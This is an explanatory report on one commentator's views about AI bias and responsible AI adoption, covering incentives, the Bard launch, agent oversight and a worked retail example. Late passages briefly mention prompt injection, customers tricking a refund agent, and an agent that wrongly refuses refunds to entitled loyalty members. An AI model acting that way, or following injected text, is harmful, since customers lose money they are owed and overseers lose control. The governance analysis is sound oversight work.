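Better incentives would not remove every obstacle. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster draws four barriers from earlier research. Two of them, a lack of power to act and an unsupportive organisational culture, fit Duke's argument well. The third is the belief that technology is neutral, so its makers are no more responsible for how it is used than a pipe manufacturer is for a gun made with its pipe. The fourth is modularity, where each team builds one part of a system, nobody understands the whole, and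 everyone thinks addressing the harm is someone else's job. A company could pay generously for fairness work and still have this problem. Ruster's list doesn't independently confirm the research by Deng and colleagues, because both drew on some of the same studies.

### Problems that emerge after release

Duke told Pilkevich that companies often learn about a harm only after launch, "maybe a year later", and then do not go back to fix it. Duke also told The Record that scholars had used and cited the Tiny Images dataset for about five years before researchers discovered its offensive labels.

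Teams can find some of these problems earlier. Duke worked with the developers of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and told The Record about the tests they wanted to run before releasing it, for example to check whether the model called a nurse "he" or "she" and how often it mentioned women, men and non-binary people. Such tests only catch problems that somebody has thought to look for, and they must happen early enough for the results to matter. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that product teams often consulted them after training a model, when any major change would threaten the launch date.

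In other cases the company knows about the problem and releases the product anyway. Before Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, one employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Members of Gennai's team judged that Bard was not ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai denied making the decision alone, saying that senior leaders approved a limited "experimental launch" after receiving the team's analysis, with further risks added. By either account, Google had the warnings before the launch, so earlier testing alone would not have stopped it.

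### Why generative AI is hard to repair

A company willing to pay to fix a problem may not know how. Duke told Pilkevich that researchers are "still not quite sure how to fix the bias problem", especially in generative AI, and gave Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures as an example. Duke said the team was trying to reduce bias, so low priority does not explain this failure well.

The right amount of variety in a generated picture depends on the request. A model that draws every doctor as a white man needs correcting, but an adjustment that adds variety to every picture would also spoil a picture of the first pope, for which far fewer people would be suitable. A team can at least count how many people from each group a recruitment model selects. For generative models, Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which practitioners struggled even to define a fair output, because there are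 so many possible outputs and it is often unclear which groups they affect.

Many practitioners also lack the training to use existing methods. Some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant. Others deleted people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information. Training would do more than new research to prevent these mistakes, so missing methods don't explain every failed repair.

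### Cases in which companies did act

Some companies have spent money on reducing bias or withdrawn a product because of it. Verdict reported that Google released a free skin tone scale to help software recognise a wider range of skin colours. The scale is a tool for measuring bias and does not repair a model, but Google paid to develop something that mainly benefits people with darker skin.

In 2022 Microsoft removed a feature that guessed people's mood, gender and age when they were analysed by Azure Face, its cloud service for analysing faces. According to Verdict, Microsoft had found inaccuracies and racial bias in the feature. The company kept the technology in Seeing AI, an app for people with visual impairments. This is better evidence against Duke's argument than the Photos case, because Microsoft took a function away from business customers. But Microsoft still removed the feature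 rather than repairing it, and if the incentive argument is right, companies will prefer removal.

Duke raised IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset as proof that "some companies do care". IBM built it to represent a wider range of people, then shut it down after a backlash because, Duke says, the company had taken the pictures from the internet without proper rights. IBM was willing to invest but had not solved the problem of consent. Paying photographers, as Diverse AI plans to do, could help with that but makes the data more expensive.

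### The claim that bias has improved by no more than 5%

Pilkevich quoted Duke as saying that the bias problem "hasn't improved more than 5%" despite years of awareness. Duke did not correct the figure or give a source for it. It seems to come from Duke's interview with The Record, which asked whether anything had changed since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on bias in face recognition in 2019. Duke answered that if there had been any change, "it's not more than 5%, and it's not measurable". The podcast's description left out the caveat about measurement and extended the remark from face recognition to all AI: "Bias in AI has improved less than 5%".

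Duke's evidence in the earlier interview was two anecdotes about Amazon. The company's recruitment tool was biased against women in 2018, and in 2023 its voice assistant, Alexa, told someone who asked about a Women's World Cup match that there was no match. The anecdotes involve different products and different kinds of mistake, so they cannot show a rate of improvement.

Any percentage would also depend on how the gap between groups is measured. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches 100 people in every 100,000 from one group and 10 in every 100,000 from another, and a new version cuts these figures to 50 and 5. The difference has halved, from 90 to 45, but people in the first group are still ten times as likely to be wrongly matched.

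Current figures do not settle the question. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a 2025 study in which researchers manually reviewed reported AI incidents and found that almost half involved diversity or inclusion issues, most prominently discrimination by race, gender or age. This suggests bias is still common among reported failures, but a single measurement can't show whether it is becoming more or less so. Malone-Gawu cites a 56% increase in AI-related incidents from the 2025 AI Index Report, an annual survey of the field. That figure covers incidents of every kind, and it could rise because more people are using AI, even if each system were becoming fairer. Testing Duke's claim would require repeating the same measurements on comparable systems over several years and publishing the error rates for each group.

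## Duke's advice to organisations starting a responsible AI programme

Duke mainly advises companies to make responsible AI part of their AI strategy from the beginning. In the 2026 interview, Duke told Pilkevich that it should be "part and parcel" of how a company introduces AI, and ideally not a separate initiative. The managers who choose an AI tool would then decide at the same time who will check its output, and pay for the checks from the same budget. A separate programme is easier to postpone or cut. But merging the two can leave responsible AI without its own staff or money, so the budget needs to list the cost of the checks.

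### The business case

People often ask Duke "how do I convince my manager to do responsible AI?", according to the University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly*, an account of a lecture Duke gave in 2023. Duke's examples of failure included lawsuits, bad publicity and deaths. In *Using responsible AI to drive innovation in your business*, an article for the software company Sage, Duke adds regulatory fines, lost profit and bankruptcy.

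These failures show that neglect can be expensive. A manager setting a budget also needs to know how likely such failures are and how much the checks would reduce that likelihood, but Duke gives no figures for either. The success stories in the Sage article don't help with this. The insurer Allstate used a predictive model that, 71% of the time, spotted customers' problems before they occurred. Toyota used cloud computing to respond to drivers' emergencies within seconds, and Mastercard uses generative AI to look for fraud. These examples support using AI, but Duke doesn't describe any safeguards at the three companies, so readers can't tell whether safeguards contributed to the results.

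Duke's argument about staff is more useful to a manager, because a company can check it against its own records. Duke told Pilkevich about companies that ordered everyone to use AI and then found that employees were reluctant or afraid to use it. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is Duke's example of relying on AI too much. Duke says it was among the first to replace a good number of its staff with AI, and then hired people back because AI could not take over its customer service. The companies might have found either problem in a small trial, while it was still cheap to correct.

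### The order of the steps

Duke gives some of the steps in the Sage article and others in the interview with Pilkevich. Together they make a sequence of six:

1. Leaders learn what AI does well and badly.
2. They name a business need that AI might meet.
3. The company runs a pilot and monitors the results.
4. It sets company-wide policies on developing and using AI.
5. It measures the return on its investment and asks staff what they think.
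6. It widens the use of AI if the results justify it.

Duke does not say whether the policies should come before or after the pilot. If the pilot involves real customers or personal data, the company needs at least a few rules before it starts. It can write the full policy once it has seen what goes wrong.

For the first step, Duke rates AI highly for scheduling, meeting notes and summarising documents, but much less highly for writing copy. Duke suggests learning material that includes Duke's own books and online course, and so has a commercial interest in this advice, although other courses would do as well.

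Duke also wants company policies to consider how much time people spend using AI, out of concern that they will stop thinking for themselves. *Responsible Business in an AI World* (2026), a framework for British companies from the charity Business in the Community, similarly warns that employees who trust a system may stop questioning its output and lose some of their professional judgement.

### Which step comes first

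Duke has called three different things the first step. One is literacy, and the other two, a sense of responsibility and a set of written principles, both come from a list Duke gave Future Medicine in 2023. In European Business Magazine's *Championing Responsible AI*, an interview that seems to date from the same year, Duke was already telling businesses to educate themselves and their staff before adopting generative AI, so the difference is not simply a later change of position.

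The three answers make more sense as advice to different people. Anyone who works on an AI system can take responsibility for their own part of it without waiting for the company. An organisation that builds AI needs principles to decide which projects to accept. A chief executive, the person Pilkevich asked about, may first need to find out what AI can do. But the two answers from 2023 belong to one framework for the same readers, so this doesn't fully reconcile them. If a company needs all three, literacy should probably come before principles, because leaders who don't understand a use of AI can't sensibly decide whether to rule it out.

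None of the three recommendations puts anyone in charge. Staff who have taken a course may recognise that a product is unsafe but have no power to stop its release. Speakers Associates promotes Duke's talks with the complaint that "no one owns the question" of whether a company should have built a system at all, but the starting advice Duke gave Pilkevich doesn't assign that question to anyone.

The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* makes accountability the first step. It asks companies to appoint a senior leader with the authority and understanding of AI to oversee every use of it, which makes AI literacy a qualification for the job. Business in the Community also asks beginners to record their main AI risks and who is responsible for them, and to list every AI tool they use. It expects basic principles at this stage and fully developed ones only at the third of its four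 levels of experience. The charity based its framework on five workshops with businesses, academics and government, but its governance chapter has no case study of a beginner. It therefore offers little more evidence than Duke does that its order of steps works.

### Advice for companies that build AI

Duke told Verdict in 2023 that companies should take "baby steps" towards more ethical AI, and should test their models for bias with benchmarks that match the possible uses of their technology. For example, a chatbot could pass a general test for offensive sentences and still give worse mortgage advice to people with foreign names. The builder of a general-purpose model can't test every use, so the companies that buy it have to do some of the testing themselves.

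Duke also suggests making models fairer by training them on synthetic data, which a program generates. A team could use it to add examples of people who rarely appear in the original data. But the generator has learned from existing data and can copy its biases. Google's Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin, so a team that used it to fill gaps in a set of photographs might have made the gaps worse. The team would have to count who appears in the generated pictures and then test the finished model on photographs of real people.

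Duke also suggests putting datasets in a public directory, partly to comply with regulation. Outsiders can then look for errors, though they may take years to find them, as they did with the offensive labels in Tiny Images. A company can't publish medical records or job applications, but it could publish a data card describing them.

Builders still have to fit these tasks into a busy schedule. Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, in *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* (2026), propose a way for small medical companies to do this. Their framework, SAFE-AI, is unrelated to Duke and Giudici's SAFE-HAI. A development team using it writes each ethical concern on a card, breaks it into tasks and adds them to the backlog, the list of work waiting for its programmers. Each card gets a time estimate and an owner. For a card called "Minimize Gender Bias", the tasks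 include checking the balance of the training data, comparing the model's accuracy by gender and comparing outcomes such as referral rates. When someone changes the model, the product owner and the technical lead decide together whether to repeat the checks.

Nemteanu and colleagues' framework is more specific about ownership than Duke's advice, but they have not yet tried it on a product. In their planned pilot, they will record the hours spent, the number of fairness metrics chosen and staff opinions, so even good results would not show that the framework makes medical software fairer to patients.

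### Advice for companies that buy AI

A company that buys AI usually can't retrain the model or inspect its data. Duke told Pilkevich that buyers should think about "responsible procurement", but did not list any checks. A buyer could usefully ask a supplier which languages and groups of people it tested the product on, what it does with customers' data, whether the buyer can see the logs, and how much warning it gives before changing the model.

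Suppliers sometimes add AI features to software a company already has. Duke complained that people who use Windows or Google's products have to use AI whether they want to or not. Procurement checks won't catch these additions. Business in the Community recommends that companies list their AI tools, and such a list could include the new features if someone keeps it up to date.

Buyers also need to train their staff. Duke's examples in Birmingham included the New York lawyers fined for submitting a legal brief with fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Teaching the lawyers to look up every case would probably have prevented this, while choosing a different supplier might not have.

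Duke says customers need to know when they are dealing with an AI agent. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority sets a slightly lower standard in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which says businesses should tell customers if knowing this might affect their decisions. It also holds a business responsible for an agent's actions just as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The maximum fine for breaking consumer law is 10% of worldwide turnover, which gives a manager a more concrete reason to act than Duke's general warning about fines.

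### Limits on AI agents

Duke's firmest advice in 2026 was that companies should log what each AI agent does and never give one "100% autonomy". Duke called agents "half-baked" and said they were not ready for full use.

Many companies are using AI agents anyway. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says coding assistants and customer-service agents are already transforming workplaces. Its examples include a software agent that can browse the web and write, test and release code independently. "Half-baked" is therefore a poor description of what agents can do, though it fits their security better. An agent that is excellent at its job may still be open to prompt injection, and the more systems it can access, the more damage it can do. Duke was worried about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal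 assistant. IMDA likewise advises against using it as supplied with sensitive data or for financial transactions.

Duke's rule needs a definition of full autonomy. IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how far it decides for itself what to do) from its "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do). An agent that plans all its own work but can only read public web pages may be safer than one that follows a fixed procedure but can delete customer records.

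One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can set such limits. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then divided the requests into three groups:

- The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The person who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's records every two weeks.
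- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The first group follows Duke's rule only if an audit up to two weeks later counts as human control. Requiring an engineer to approve every password reset would remove most of the benefit, and Business in the Community calls reviewing every output "neither practical nor proportionate" in complex settings. People who approve hundreds of routine actions also tend to stop paying attention, so IMDA suggests monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Dayos cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year, but its results are less informative than its method because it sells the platform its agent runs on and the case study has no figure for how often the agent was wrong.

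### Example: a retailer buys a customer-service agent

Suppose an online clothes shop wants to buy an agent that answers questions about orders and handles refunds. Most of the steps below come from Duke, but the owners, records and figures are hypothetical, as is the decision to put someone in charge first.

| Step | Decision | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put someone in charge | Who can pause or stop the agent | Chief executive | Written appointment of the operations director |
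| Learn | Which requests suit an agent, and what consumer law requires | Operations director | Notes from training and a demonstration |
| Name a need | Shorten waits for refunds and order queries, but leave complaints to people | Head of customer service | Current waiting times, costs and error rates |
| Buy | Which supplier offers full logs and warning of changes | Head of purchasing | Supplier's answers and the contract |
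| Set rules for the pilot | Tell customers they are talking to AI, and let it approve refunds of up to £100 | Operations director | Short policy and list of the agent's permissions |
| Run the pilot | Which conversations staff will check | Customer service manager | Activity log and results of the checks |
| Measure | Whether the agent stayed within error limits set in advance | Head of finance | Costs, errors, complaints and a staff survey |
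| Widen or stop | Whether to expand, repeat or end the pilot, and which rules to make company policy | Operations director | Signed decision with reasons |

The shop gives members of its loyalty scheme 60 days to return goods instead of the usual 30. During the pilot, an experienced employee checks 200 refund conversations and finds six (3%) in which the agent wrongly held a member to the 30-day limit. The CMA uses a very similar mistake as an example and advises businesses to correct the agent's instructions quickly. If the shop receives 50,000 refund requests a year, an error rate of 3% would mean 1,500 wrongful refusals. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. The shop's staff may make the same mistake, so it needs to know their error rate from before the pilot.

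Measuring return on investment, as Duke recommends, would not reveal this problem and might hide it, because each refund the agent wrongly refuses saves the shop money. The staff survey could reveal it if the people who handle complaints notice a pattern, but counting wrongful refusals separately is safer.

New instructions may not be enough to correct the agent. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through controls in the system where possible, because an agent may "forget" instructions in its prompt. The shop could remove the agent's ability to refuse a refund, so that it must approve the request or pass it to a person. In practice, the shop will reverse a refusal only if the customer complains or an employee checks the conversation. The £100 limit on approvals protects the shop from customers who trick the agent into paying them.

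The operations director then decides whether to use the agent more widely. The head of customer service knows more about refunds, but would be a worse choice if the savings went to that department's budget. If wrongful refusals remain above the limit the shop set before the pilot, the operations director can switch the agent off without anyone else's agreement.
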